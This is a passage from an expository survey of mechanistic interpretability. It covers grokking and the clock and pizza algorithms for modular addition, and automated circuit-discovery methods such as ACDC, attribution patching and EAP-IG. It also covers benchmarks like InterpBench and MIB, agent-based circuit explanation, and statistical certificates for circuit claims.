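For 100 + 50 and frequency 14, the angles are 140.2° and 70.1°, which add up to 210.3°, the angle of 37. But with a single frequency, other answers come very close. The number 45 is only 3.2° from 37 on this circle, because eight steps of 14 make 112, one short of the full circle of 113. The other frequencies separate 37 from 45. The table gives each cosine for the correct answer and three wrong ones. All frequencies have equal weights, and the totals were calculated before rounding.

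| Answer | 14 | 35 | 41 | 42 | 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 38 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 45 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 53 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

The highest-scoring wrong answers, 21 and 53, tie at 2.41 below the correct answer. The trained model gives each frequency its own weight, and these weights are large enough that a gap like this gives the correct answer a probability close to 1.

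### Keeping and removing the key frequencies

Nanda and colleagues replaced or removed parts of the model and measured the loss again.

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | $2.41\times10^{-7}$ |
| Attention weights follow a linear formula | $2.12\times10^{-7}$ |
| 433 neurons follow their fitted polynomials | $2.48\times10^{-7}$ |
| Neurons keep only waves in $a+b$ at the key frequencies | $5.54\times10^{-8}$ |
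| MLP activations keep only the ten directions | $1.19\times10^{-7}$ |
| MLP activations lose the ten directions | 5.27 |
| Logits keep only the key frequencies | $7.24\times10^{-8}$ |

Removing any one key frequency from the logits also raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did no harm.

These results differ in strength as evidence. Restricting a neuron's table to waves in $a+b$ involves averaging it over all 113 pairs with the same sum, which cancels errors that differ between those pairs. The experimenter supplies this grouping, although finding it is the model's whole task, so the lower loss is weaker evidence than it seems. Removing the ten directions raises the loss above that of a uniform guess, $\ln 113\approx4.73$, but this follows almost directly from the weights, since $W_L$ contains little else.

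Replacing the 433 neurons with polynomials is a better test of the description, because it changes values inside the model without averaging over the correct sums. This replacement raised the loss by only 3 per cent and didn't change accuracy. The test shows what the neurons compute, but not how they compute it.

### What happened during training

The model learned its training pairs quickly but did badly on the test pairs until about epoch 10,000, when its test accuracy rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. Nanda and colleagues used two measures to see what had changed before the jump:

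- Restricted loss is the loss when the logits keep only a constant and the waves in $a+b$ at the key frequencies. It falls as the rotation algorithm improves.
- Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when the logits lose the key frequencies. It stays low as long as the model can answer from memory, because memorised answers should be spread over many frequencies.

Up to epoch 1,400, training loss and excluded loss fell together, while restricted loss and test loss stayed high, so the model was memorising. From then until epoch 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall. Training and test loss stayed flat, even though the model was gradually replacing its memorised answers with the algorithm. Test loss dropped only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as weight decay removed what remained of the memorised solution. Without weight decay or another form of regularisation,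 the models didn't grok.

Both measures can only be computed after training, because they require knowing which frequencies the finished model uses. Nanda and colleagues suggest a version of excluded loss that tries all 56 frequencies and takes the highest result, but they have no way to predict when the jump will happen.

### Do other models use the same algorithm?

Four more models with the same design but different random seeds also used waves, though at other frequencies. One used only 40, 44 and 53, and another used 2, 9, 19 and 31. Weights that encode the algorithm in one model would therefore mean little in another.

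Zhong, Liu and colleagues reported a larger difference the same year in *The Clock and the Pizza*. They trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and others with constant attention, which weights all positions equally. They called the rotation algorithm the clock and found that models with constant attention use a different one, which they called the pizza.

A model with constant attention can't multiply in its heads. It can only average the two points on the circle:

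$$\frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}\cos(wa)+\cos(wb)\\ \sin(wa)+\sin(wb)\end{pmatrix}=r\begin{pmatrix}\cos s\\ \sin s\end{pmatrix},\qquad r=\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2},\quad s=\frac{w(a+b)}{2}$$

All pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, like the tips of a pair of opposite pizza slices. The model has to double the angle $s$ and ignore the sign of $r$. Absolute values do this, since

$$|r\cos s|-|r\sin s|\approx|r|\cos(2s)=|r|\cos(w(a+b))$$

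and two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value, as in the parity example. The approximation is rough. When $s$ is 22.5°, for instance, $|\cos s|-|\sin s|$ is 0.54, compared with 0.71 for $\cos(2s)$. A similar calculation gives the sine, and the logits become

$$|r|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

This is the clock's formula multiplied by $|r|$, which depends on the difference between the two inputs. When the inputs are directly opposite each other on the circle, $r$ is zero and this frequency gives no information about the sum. On an ordinary clock face, 1 and 7 average to the centre, and so do 2 and 8, even though the two pairs have different sums. The model has to rely on its other frequencies for such pairs.

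Zhong and colleagues used several measurements to tell the algorithms apart:

| Measurement | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with three circles | 91.4% | 100% |

Gradient symmetricity compares how a logit responds to small changes in each of the two input embeddings. In the pizza algorithm, the responses are the same because only the sum of the embeddings matters. The responses generally differ in the clock algorithm, where each input's effect depends on the other input.

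Distance irrelevance is the spread of the correct answer's logit among pairs with the same difference $a-b$, divided by its spread among all pairs. A low value means that the difference largely determines the logit, as in the pizza algorithm.

For the third measurement, Zhong and colleagues kept only the six largest principal components of the embeddings, which form three circles. With a single circle, the constant-attention model's accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent overall and to zero at certain differences. For single circles, the pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variance in that model's logits and the clock formula about 75 per cent. Even the wrong formula fits fairly well because the two differ only by a factor between 0 and 1.

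Zhong and colleagues also mixed the two kinds of attention in varying proportions. Models with mostly constant attention tended to learn the pizza algorithm, while those with mostly ordinary attention tended to learn the clock algorithm. Wider models needed more ordinary attention to switch to the clock. The measurements changed continuously, so some models may combine both algorithms. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer models that reached perfect validation accuracy had circular embeddings. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, most of which were left for later study.

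### The MLP as numerical integration

Absolute values show that the MLP could double an angle, but they don't explain why a trained model uses dozens of neurons for each frequency. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explains this for models with constant attention.

Each neuron mostly reads and writes a single frequency, and has a phase $\phi$, which is the shift of its input wave. In the weights, the shift of the output wave is almost exactly $2\phi$, and the neurons' phases are spread fairly evenly around the circle. Leaving aside the factor $|r|$, the sum over the neurons therefore approximates an integral over all phases:

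$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}\big[\cos(s+\phi)\big]\cos(wc+2\phi)\,d\phi=\frac{2}{3}\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The reason is that cutting off the negative half of a wave creates new frequencies:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\cos\theta)=\frac1\pi+\frac12\cos\theta+\frac{2}{3\pi}\cos2\theta-\dots$$

Multiplying by a wave in $2\phi$ and summing over all phases cancels every term except the one with the doubled angle. Each neuron contributes one rectangle to the area under the curve, and using many neurons removes most of the error in the simple absolute-value formula.

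To check this account, Yip and colleagues derived an upper bound on the MLP's error from the weights, without running all the input pairs. The bound holds for every input, but they only required a relative error below 100 per cent, which is a weak standard. They found the same pattern in another 150 transformers.

They also explained why the logits of supposed pizza models look more like a clock's than the formula predicts. These models contain a second circle at twice each key frequency. Zhong and colleagues had noticed such circles and worked out what they contribute:

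$$-\cos(w(a-b))\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

When the inputs are on opposite sides of the first circle, $w(a-b)$ is half a turn and the first factor is +1, so the second circle supplies the correct wave where the first one fails. With 0.42 times the first circle's weight, it keeps the combined factor between 0.42 and 0.72 instead of between 0 and 1. Zhong and colleagues thought these circles played little part because the main circles alone reached 99.7 per cent accuracy. But accuracy depends only on which logit is highest, so a circle can change the logits considerably without changing many answers.

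### One algorithm behind the variants?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clocks, pizzas and plain MLPs all use one abstract algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, because the pairs of remainders repeat only every 7 × 13 = 91 numbers.

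A prime such as 113 has no smaller factors to use in this way, but each frequency can still narrow the answer to numbers that lie close together on its circle. McCracken and colleagues call such a set of numbers an approximate coset. In the worked example, frequency 14 leaves both 37 and 45 as strong candidates, and frequency 35 rules out 45.

The theory also predicts that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By its formula, four random frequencies for modulus 113 have at least a 50% chance of putting the correct answer ahead of every wrong one by more than 0.1 per frequency. The five in Nanda's model give a lead of 0.48 per frequency. In trained models, the number of frequencies grew roughly logarithmically over a wide range of moduli, except in one-layer MLPs without learned embeddings, which used every available frequency.

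McCracken and colleagues found that, before the ReLU, most first-layer neurons are close to a sum of one wave in $a$ and one in $b$. This is consistent with the products that Nanda and colleagues found, because the earlier study fitted the activations after the ReLU, which itself creates products. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that the abstract algorithm is compatible with different circuits. It describes how the frequencies jointly pick out the answer, while the clock and the pizza describe how a model processes each frequency.

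Some of the same researchers later made the stronger claim that the clock doesn't occur naturally in trained models (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025, *On the geometry and topology of representations*). They downloaded a clock model and a pizza model from the original study and applied PCA to the inputs of the neurons that share a frequency. In both models, two components explained more than 99 per cent of the variance and formed the filled disc expected of a pizza model. Across hundreds of models, the input pairs that activated neurons most strongly had very similar distributions under constant and ordinary attention.

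Their proof that the clock can't occur assumes that each neuron's input is only the sum of one wave in $a$ and one in $b$, so the claim depends on how well trained models fit that description. They report in an appendix that some neurons in models with ordinary attention also receive a wave in $a+b$, which attention must have produced by multiplying. Gradient symmetricity still separated the two kinds of model strongly, though not in every case. The evidence suggests that the two kinds differ in degree, with ordinary attention doing some of the multiplication and the MLP doing the rest.

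The terminology hasn't settled either. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026), which builds a multilingual version of the task, still describes Nanda's model as a clock, but the model may well be a mixture. Its heads compute products for frequencies 35 and 52 but apparently not for 14 and 41, so the neuron inputs should form a cleaner disc for 14 and 41 than for 35 and 52. Nanda and colleagues published the model's weights, so anyone can check this by caching activations on all 12,769 input pairs.

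## Can the search for components be automated and checked?

Researchers worked out the bracket checker and the modular adder by hand, deciding at each step which component to examine next. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) divides this work into three steps. The researcher chooses a task, a set of inputs and a measure of performance, then decides what counts as a component, and finally patches repeatedly to remove everything the task doesn't need. The paper automates the third step. The result still depends on the first two, and someone still has to explain what the remaining components do.

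### Pruning one connection at a time

The ACDC algorithm treats the model as a graph. The nodes are components such as heads and MLPs, and an edge connects two components if the later one reads the earlier one's output. Every component reads the sum of all earlier outputs from the residual stream, so even GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges.

ACDC first runs the corrupted inputs and caches their activations. It then starts with the whole graph and works backwards from the output:

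1. Take one edge into the current component and replace what passes along it with the corrupted value.
2. Measure how far the model's predictions now are from those of the full model.
3. If this distance has grown by less than a threshold $\tau$, leave the edge corrupted for the rest of the search. Otherwise, restore it.
4. After testing every edge into this component, move on to an earlier one.

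The distance is the KL divergence. If the full model gives token $t$ the probability $p_t$ and the pruned model gives it $q_t$, the divergence is

$$D=\sum_t p_t\ln\frac{p_t}{q_t}$$

It is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and positive otherwise.

ACDC kept 68 edges on the greater-than task, in which GPT-2 small picks an end year later than the start year. Researchers had already found all 68 by hand, and the edges covered all five component types in the known circuit.

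ACDC never restores an edge it has removed, so the order of the tests can matter. In the earlier example, two heads feed a maximum and either head is enough. ACDC removes the first head it tests because doing so changes nothing. The second head is now necessary, so it stays. Testing them in the opposite order would keep the other head, and neither circuit would show that the model has both. Conmy and colleagues saw the order affect their results in one case.

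The threshold also limits the damage from each removal but not the total. A thousand removals that each add 0.0009 to the divergence all pass a threshold of 0.001, yet together they add 0.9.

Automated search can also miss components that work against the right answer. When Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on the names task with the logit difference as the measure, it did not recover the heads that lower the answer's score, because removing them improves the logit difference. KL divergence counts any change in the predictions as damage, but ACDC still found these heads only at very small thresholds when using it.

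### Estimating every patch from one gradient

ACDC runs a separate forward pass for each edge it tests. This is practical in a small model, but the number of passes grows quickly. In Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, a prompt of 1,024 tokens produces 2.7 billion neuron activations that a researcher could patch.

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced a way to estimate all the effects at once. Let $F(a)$ be the measure of performance as a function of one activation $a$. Patching the corrupted value into the clean run changes the measure by $F(a_{\text{corr}})-F(a_{\text{clean}})$. If $F$ is nearly a straight line between the two values, its slope at the clean value is enough to predict the change:

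$$F(a_{\text{corr}})-F(a_{\text{clean}})\approx(a_{\text{corr}}-a_{\text{clean}})\cdot\nabla_a F\,\big|_{\text{clean}}$$

The difference on the right is calculated from the clean and corrupted caches. One backward pass, the calculation used to train networks, gives the gradient for every activation. Scoring every component for a pair of inputs therefore takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

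*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) applied attribution patching to the edges between components. This method, edge attribution patching (EAP), scores each edge by multiplying the change in the earlier component's output by the gradient at the later component's input. It then keeps the $k$ edges with the largest absolute scores.

The estimate fails when $F$ is flat at the clean value but not on the way to the corrupted one. Suppose $F(x)=\tanh(x)$, with $x=3$ in the clean run and $x=0$ in the corrupted run. The true change is

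$$\tanh(0)-\tanh(3)=-0.995$$

while the estimate is

$$(0-3)\,(1-\tanh^2 3)=-3\times0.00987=-0.030$$

The estimate captures only 3 per cent of the effect, so ranking edges by score could easily discard an important one. The slope at the corrupted value is 1, and the resulting estimate of −3 is no better.

EAP fails more completely when its measure is KL divergence from the full model. This divergence is zero in the clean run, which is its minimum, so the gradient is zero and every edge gets a score of zero. EAP therefore requires a different measure, such as the logit difference.

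*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) solves both problems by averaging the gradient at several points between the two inputs. The method is called EAP-IG, after integrated gradients. In the example, the average slope of $\tanh$ between 0 and 3 is $0.995/3=0.332$, and multiplying it by −3 gives −0.995, the true change. This works for any function of one variable, because the average slope times the change in input equals the change in output.

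In practice, the researcher can measure the slope at only a few points, and *Have Faith in Faithfulness* uses five. Dividing the range from 0 to 3 into five equal steps and taking the slope in the middle of each gives 0.915, 0.487, 0.181, 0.058 and 0.018. The average is 0.332, so the estimate is again −0.995. Taking the slope at the upper end of each step gives −0.70, which is less accurate but still far better than −0.030.

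The repair is only approximate in a whole network. EAP-IG blends the embeddings of the two inputs, so all the activations change together along the path, while a real patch changes one activation and leaves the others at their clean values. EAP-IG therefore averages the slope over a slightly different change from the one whose effect the researcher wants to predict.

EAP-IG also makes it possible to search with KL divergence. *Beyond Patching* (2026) counts this as an advantage because researchers usually judge the finished circuit by the same measure. But a good final score then partly reflects what the search selected for, so it is weaker evidence that the model itself uses the circuit. EAP-IG still needs a corrupted input that lines up with the clean one.

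### AtP* and relevance patching

Saturation is especially common in attention. If a head puts nearly all its weight on one position, a small change to a query or key barely affects the weights, but a full patch may move them to another position. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculate the new attention weights exactly and use the linear estimate only for the steps after them. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

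Their second change deals with effects that cancel. Suppose patching a head raises the measure by 2.0 directly and lowers it by 1.8 through one later layer, so the true effect is 0.2. If the linear estimate of the later layer's response is 11 per cent too large, the two estimated effects cancel and the head scores 0.

To prevent this, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once for each layer, with the gradient through that layer set to zero. They add up the absolute scores and divide by the number of layers minus one. When the later layer is blocked, the 2.0 remains, so in a 12-layer model the head's score is $2.0/11$, or about 0.18.

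Attribution patching with both changes is called AtP\*. Kramár and colleagues use its scores to shortlist components, then patch the highest-ranked ones individually to rule out any that the estimate overrated. To check for components it missed, they patch random groups of the remaining ones and use the results to put a likely upper bound on the size of any missed effect.

*RelP* (2025) replaces the gradient with a different coefficient. Its method, relevance patching, passes credit from the output back through the layers in proportion to what each input contributed, as UNPACK does, but keeps the total credit the same from layer to layer. It then multiplies the resulting coefficient by the difference between the two cached activations.

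In the $\tanh$ example, there is only one input, so a proportional rule gives it the whole output of 0.995. The coefficient is $0.995/3=0.332$, and multiplying it by the input's change of −3 gives the correct change in output, −0.995. The estimate is correct here because the corrupted value is zero. If it were 1, the estimate would be −0.66 and the true change −0.23. Relevance patching avoids the flat gradient with a single backward pass, but an input's proportional share of the output isn't generally the same as the effect of replacing that input.

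### Models built to contain a known circuit

Early tests compared the results of automated searches with circuits that researchers had found by hand. Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that those circuits can contain unnecessary edges and lack important ones, so a search result that differs from them could be correct.

*Tracr* (2023) compiles a program into the weights of a transformer, so the true circuit is known before anyone searches for it. The program is written in RASP, a small language for operations that attention and MLPs can carry out. For example, one program computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. For the input a, x, b, x, the answers are 0, 0.5, 0.33 and 0.5. In a two-layer version, the first MLP marks each x with a 1, and a head in the second layer averages the marks up to the current position.

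Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two compiled models, one of which ran this program. The search did poorly on both when it replaced activations with ones from corrupted inputs. When it replaced them with zeros, it recovered the circuits perfectly at any threshold above zero. The models and the correct circuits were the same in both tests, so the difference came from the values the patch inserted.

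Compiled models also differ from trained ones in that most of their weights and activations are zero, no two features share a direction, and the task uses only a small part of the available space. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained new transformers to contain the compiled circuits. They assigned each compiled head to a randomly chosen head in the same layer of the new model, and each compiled MLP to the MLP in the same layer. The new models had up to four heads per layer, so some heads had no assigned role.

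Training used three losses:

- The behaviour loss requires the right answer on ordinary inputs.
- The interchange loss patches an assigned component with its activation from a second input. The output has to match the compiled model's output after the same patch.
- The strictness loss patches a component with no assigned role and requires the answer to stay correct.

Without the third loss, the models answered correctly and passed the interchange tests, but components outside the intended circuit still affected the output. Gupta and colleagues trained the 16 models in their main evaluation until both kinds of patch always gave the required output on the validation data. The full collection has 86 models, 85 based on compiled programs and one on a simplified circuit for the names task.

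### How well the searches recovered the circuits

Gupta and colleagues scored each search by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the search ranks a randomly chosen edge of the true circuit above a randomly chosen edge outside it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table shows how each method compared with ACDC on the 16 models.

| Method | How it selects | Comparison with ACDC |
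|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | averaged gradients for edges | no significant difference |
| Subnetwork probing on edges | learns which edges to switch off | significantly worse |
| Subnetwork probing on components | learns which components to switch off | significantly worse (p ≈ 0.0004) |
| EAP | one gradient for each edge | significantly worse, with poor recovery |

A second statistic measures how often ACDC would score higher than another method if each ran on a randomly chosen model. It was 74 per cent against subnetwork probing on components, and ranged from 54 to 91 per cent across the methods. An earlier comparison on a few tasks, most of them with circuits found by hand, showed no clear difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing.

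The models' gradients were very small, possibly because training had continued until every answer was right. This is the same problem as on the flat part of the $\tanh$ curve, and it would explain why EAP failed while EAP-IG did not. Gupta and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC on these tasks. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because a test on 16 models can miss a real difference. On one model, every method except EAP beat ACDC.

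The trained models are more realistic than the compiled ones. In one task, the output weights of the trained model's first MLP had nearly the same distribution as in an ordinarily trained model. Gupta and colleagues also removed the components that ACDC had rejected and measured accuracy at different thresholds. In 11 tasks, the trained models' accuracy correlated better with that of ordinary models than the compiled models' accuracy did.

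But setting components outside the circuit to zero still changed some answers. Either zero ablation is misleading here, as it often is, or the intended circuits leave out a small part of the mechanism. Each model also does only one task.

The training probably also makes the search easier. The interchange loss trains the model to change its answer as the program specifies when the researcher patches an assigned component, so it penalises any other component that restores the old answer. In ordinary models, other components often do restore it, as the previous sections showed, so a search that does well on InterpBench could still miss these backups in a language model.

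### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

When a model's circuit is unknown, researchers can still compare how well the selected components reproduce the model's behaviour. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) provides a benchmark for this with four tasks: the names task, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions. It uses four language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B, and a fifth model trained to contain a known circuit. Each input comes with fixed corrupted versions, so every method is tested on the same problem.

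The benchmark's faithfulness measure, $f$, has the same form as the recovery score for patching. It is 0 for an empty circuit, with every component ablated, and 1 for a circuit with the same logit difference as the full model.

Mueller and colleagues didn't want a method's score to depend on its threshold. They build circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1 to 100 per cent of the edges, and combine the results into two scores. With $k$ for the share of edges in the circuit:

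$$\text{CPR}=\int_0^1 f(k)\,dk,\qquad \text{CMD}=\int_0^1\lvert1-f(k)\rvert\,dk$$

A high CPR means the method finds components that help with the task, and a low CMD means the circuits behave like the full model. Leaving out components that lower the right answer's score can improve CPR but worsen CMD. For example, if the logit difference is 4 in the full model and −4 in the empty circuit, leaving these components out might raise the circuit's logit difference to 5.6. This gives a faithfulness of 1.2, which adds an error of 0.2 to CMD.

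Both scores give large circuits a lot of weight, because half the range of $k$ lies between 50 and 100 per cent of the edges and only a hundredth of it lies below 1 per cent. A researcher who wants a circuit small enough to explain should check the faithfulness at that size as well as the total score.

In the original comparison, gradient-based scores and methods that learn which edges to switch off did best. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) notes that EAP-IG with blended inputs had the best average, though other gradient-based methods were competitive. GPT-2 small contributes little to this ranking beyond the names task, where it answers 92 per cent of questions correctly, compared with at most 9 per cent on any other task.

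*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, November 2025) reports the results of a competition based on the benchmark. In the part on finding components, combining several methods brought notable gains, as did regularisation, which discourages a search from fitting its training examples too closely. Only three teams entered this part, with eight methods in total. In a second part, on finding the variables inside an activation, a single team improved on earlier results with low-dimensional and non-linear projections.

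### Can an AI agent explain the components?

Finding a circuit does not show what each component does. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents, language models that write and run code, can work this out. They used 84 InterpBench models, whose circuits have 163 components in total. They left out the names task because the agents might remember the published explanation.

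Each agent received the model, the list of components in its circuit, and examples of inputs and outputs, but no description of the task. It examined the components one at a time. For each one, it wrote code to inspect activations and attention patterns, proposed what the component does, and then tested the proposal by ablation or patching. If the test contradicted the proposal, the agent had to make a new proposal. It had ready-made functions for these steps and up to five attempts to make its code run.

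Finally, the agent gave each component one of five labels, such as "indicator" for marking a certain token or "aggregator" for combining information across positions. It also described each component and the whole task in words. Two language models graded the descriptions against the original program, and Khan and colleagues kept the lower grade. These grades agreed well with those of two human judges on a sample of ten tasks.

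| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of component descriptions, from 0 to 1 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct task descriptions | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without error | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The labels are the easiest part, since always answering "mapper", the most common label, would be right for 72 of the 163 components, or 44 per cent. The descriptions are harder, and the best agents got only about 59 per cent of the available marks. Agents scored higher on the task descriptions, perhaps because they can often guess the task from the examples without understanding the circuit.

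The three stronger models usually made proposals that fitted their observations. Most failures came later, from incomplete tests, code that didn't run, or proposals that the agent never confirmed or ruled out. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, but nearly half of its code failed. An agent that combined GPT-5.4's plans with Claude's more reliable code might do better than either model.

These circuits have two components on average. Khan and colleagues also tested the agents on a ten-component circuit in Llama 3 8B that adds three numbers. Claude explained eight of the components correctly, and GPT-5.4 explained six correctly and three partly. Both worked out the main route by which the numbers reach the final position. This is encouraging, but it's one circuit, and the agents started with a list of components that someone else had found.

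### What determines the size of a circuit?

The number of edges in a circuit depends on the threshold and the inputs as well as the model, though reports often present it as a property of the model alone. Suppose removing five edges one at a time changes the measure by 0.50, 0.20, 0.06, 0.04 and 0.01. The circuit has three edges at a threshold of 0.05 and four at 0.03. If different inputs raise the fourth effect to 0.055, the circuit has four edges at the 0.05 threshold too, even though the model may be doing the same calculation.

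Makou and colleagues found this pattern in five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to copy a sequence, for example by continuing A B C D … A B C with D. They sorted the tokens into four bands by how common they were in the training data. They then ran ACDC three times on each band and on a mixed control set, which gave 75 circuits across the five models.

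The circuits for rare tokens were consistently larger, and circuits for different bands had different edges. But edges found with only one band also improved performance on the others, and a core that most bands shared recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. Repeated runs on the same band produced different edges with the same function. The differences between circuits could therefore easily have misled a researcher into concluding that the model copies rare and common tokens by different mechanisms.

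As a check, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or answer from memory, depending on a cue. Direct ablation showed that six of these models used different components for the two tasks, and the same tests detected the difference. The negative result for rare and common tokens is therefore unlikely to mean that the tests can't detect separate mechanisms.

Makou and colleagues also found a problem with how researchers often test a circuit. If ACDC selects one edge from a head, some tests keep all the edges from that head, including those that ACDC rejected. Keeping only the selected edges lowered accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Many circuits that had seemed faithful were relying on edges that weren't in them. They recommend testing only the selected edges and repeating the search to see which edges appear in most runs.

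### Does a circuit belong to its task?

A useful circuit should contain largely the same components for different examples of a task and different components for unrelated tasks. Li and Subramani (2026) tested for both properties in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, using EAP-IG and relevance patching on five language models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks, including the names task, addition and Boolean logic.

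For each of 1,000 examples per task, they kept the 10 per cent of components with the highest scores. The task's circuit consisted of the components that appeared in at least half of these selections. They then measured how much of a typical example's selection the circuit covered, first with heads and whole MLPs as components and then with single MLP neurons.

| Components | Covered, EAP-IG | Covered, relevance patching |
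|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs | 88.6% | 78.4% |
| Single neurons | 3.9% | 4.5% |

By this measure, circuits of heads and MLPs are consistent. For most tasks, zeroing the circuit also hurt performance more than zeroing a random set of the same size and type, but zeroing another task's circuit hurt nearly as much. Zeroing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy more than zeroing other tasks' circuits by only 0.7 percentage points for circuits found with EAP-IG, and by 5.4 points for those found with relevance patching.

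For circuits of neurons, by contrast, removing a task's own neurons harmed performance on that task far more than removing another task's neurons did, but few of the neurons recurred from one example to the next.

The size of the components explains much of this. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, 26 of them MLPs, so a circuit made of the top 10 per cent has 23 components. With EAP-IG, MLPs made up over 90 per cent of the circuits in the Gemma models. Such a circuit has to contain most of the model's MLPs whatever the task, so circuits for different tasks can't differ much, and few other MLPs remain for a matching random set.

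Li and Subramani also compared EAP-IG and relevance patching using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of components two circuits share by the number that appear in either. For the same task, the two methods' circuits had an average index of 0.23, while circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an index of 0.56. So changing the search method changed the circuit more than changing the task did. For small models, this is a reason to run at least two methods and patch the components on which they disagree.

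### Certifying a claim about a circuit

Even with a fixed threshold, a circuit may pass a test on a sample of inputs by luck. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, developed certificates that limit the probability of such an error. They define circuit size using interchange interventions, which patch activations from one input into the model's run on another input that calls for a different answer. A set of components succeeds if patching it makes the model give the first input's answer. The circuit size at threshold 0.9 is the number of components in the smallest set that succeeds more than 90 per cent of the time.

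They first calculated this exactly for 30 recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and carry the values of six hidden units from step to step. Each network tracked whether the number of ones so far was odd or even, and all 30 were 100 per cent accurate.

| Hidden units needed | Networks |
|---|---|
| 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 19 |
| 4 | 1 |

They did the same for the names task in GPT-2 small and five models with the same architecture, which differed from one another only in their random seed. All six answered at least 98.9 per cent of the prompts correctly. GPT-2 small needed three heads, while the other five needed two each. At a threshold of 0.95, some of these five also needed three. Models with similar accuracy can therefore have different circuits, and a small difference in success rate can change the reported circuit size by one head.

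Wang and colleagues' circuit for the same task has 26 heads, but the two numbers don't conflict. In their search, He and colleagues patch heads only at the last token to find which ones are enough to change the answer. The cached outputs of these heads already reflect what the earlier heads computed, so the set doesn't have to include the earlier heads.

When there are too many inputs to try them all, the researcher draws pairs of inputs at random and keeps a running score. A simplified certificate for the claim that one set of heads succeeds more than 90 per cent of the time starts at 1. The researcher multiplies it by $0.95/0.90\approx1.056$ after each success and by $0.05/0.10=0.5$ after each failure. If the true success rate is exactly 0.90, the score stays the same on average:

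$$0.90\times\frac{0.95}{0.90}+0.10\times\frac{0.05}{0.10}=1$$

If the success rate is lower, the score falls on average and has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however long the researcher continues. The researcher can therefore assert the claim once the score reaches 20, with an error probability of at most 5 per cent. Reaching 20 takes 56 successes if there are no failures, and each failure adds about 13 more. A set with a true success rate of 95 per cent needs about 180 interventions.

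To test the claim that at most three heads are enough, the researcher can average the scores of many candidate sets, because only one set has to succeed. With 1,000 candidates, the successful set needs a score of 20,000 if the others contribute nothing, which takes only about three times as many interventions on that set as testing it alone would. Testing the claim that no smaller set is enough takes far more interventions, because the researcher has to rule out every smaller set. In the larger language models that He and colleagues tested, ruling out all single heads took about 1,000 interventions, and ruling out all pairs took between 100,000 and 300,000.

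The usual method, which measures success on a fixed batch of prompts, is much less reliable than the certificates. He and colleagues set the threshold half a percentage point above the best set's true success rate, so any claim that a set reached it was false. The usual method still accepted such a claim 38 per cent of the time with 100 prompts for each candidate, and 16 per cent of the time with 2,000. The certificates accepted none in 3,600 attempts.

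He and colleagues then tested seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. Before collecting the data, they registered each claim and the number of interventions they expected it to need. They certified 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions each. The number needed increases with the inverse square of the gap between the success rate and the threshold, so halving the gap requires about four times as many interventions.

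A certificate covers only the chosen inputs, patches and threshold. It doesn't show what the heads compute or whether they could do the task without the rest of the model. The study didn't include small transformers trained on a single algorithm, such as the bracket checker or the modular adder. Sampling may be unnecessary for the smallest of these. Strings of six brackets form 64 × 64 = 4,096 ordered pairs, so a researcher can run them all and calculate the exact success rate. The adder has about 163 million ordered pairs of inputs, which makes a certificate more attractive, especially when testing many sets of neurons.
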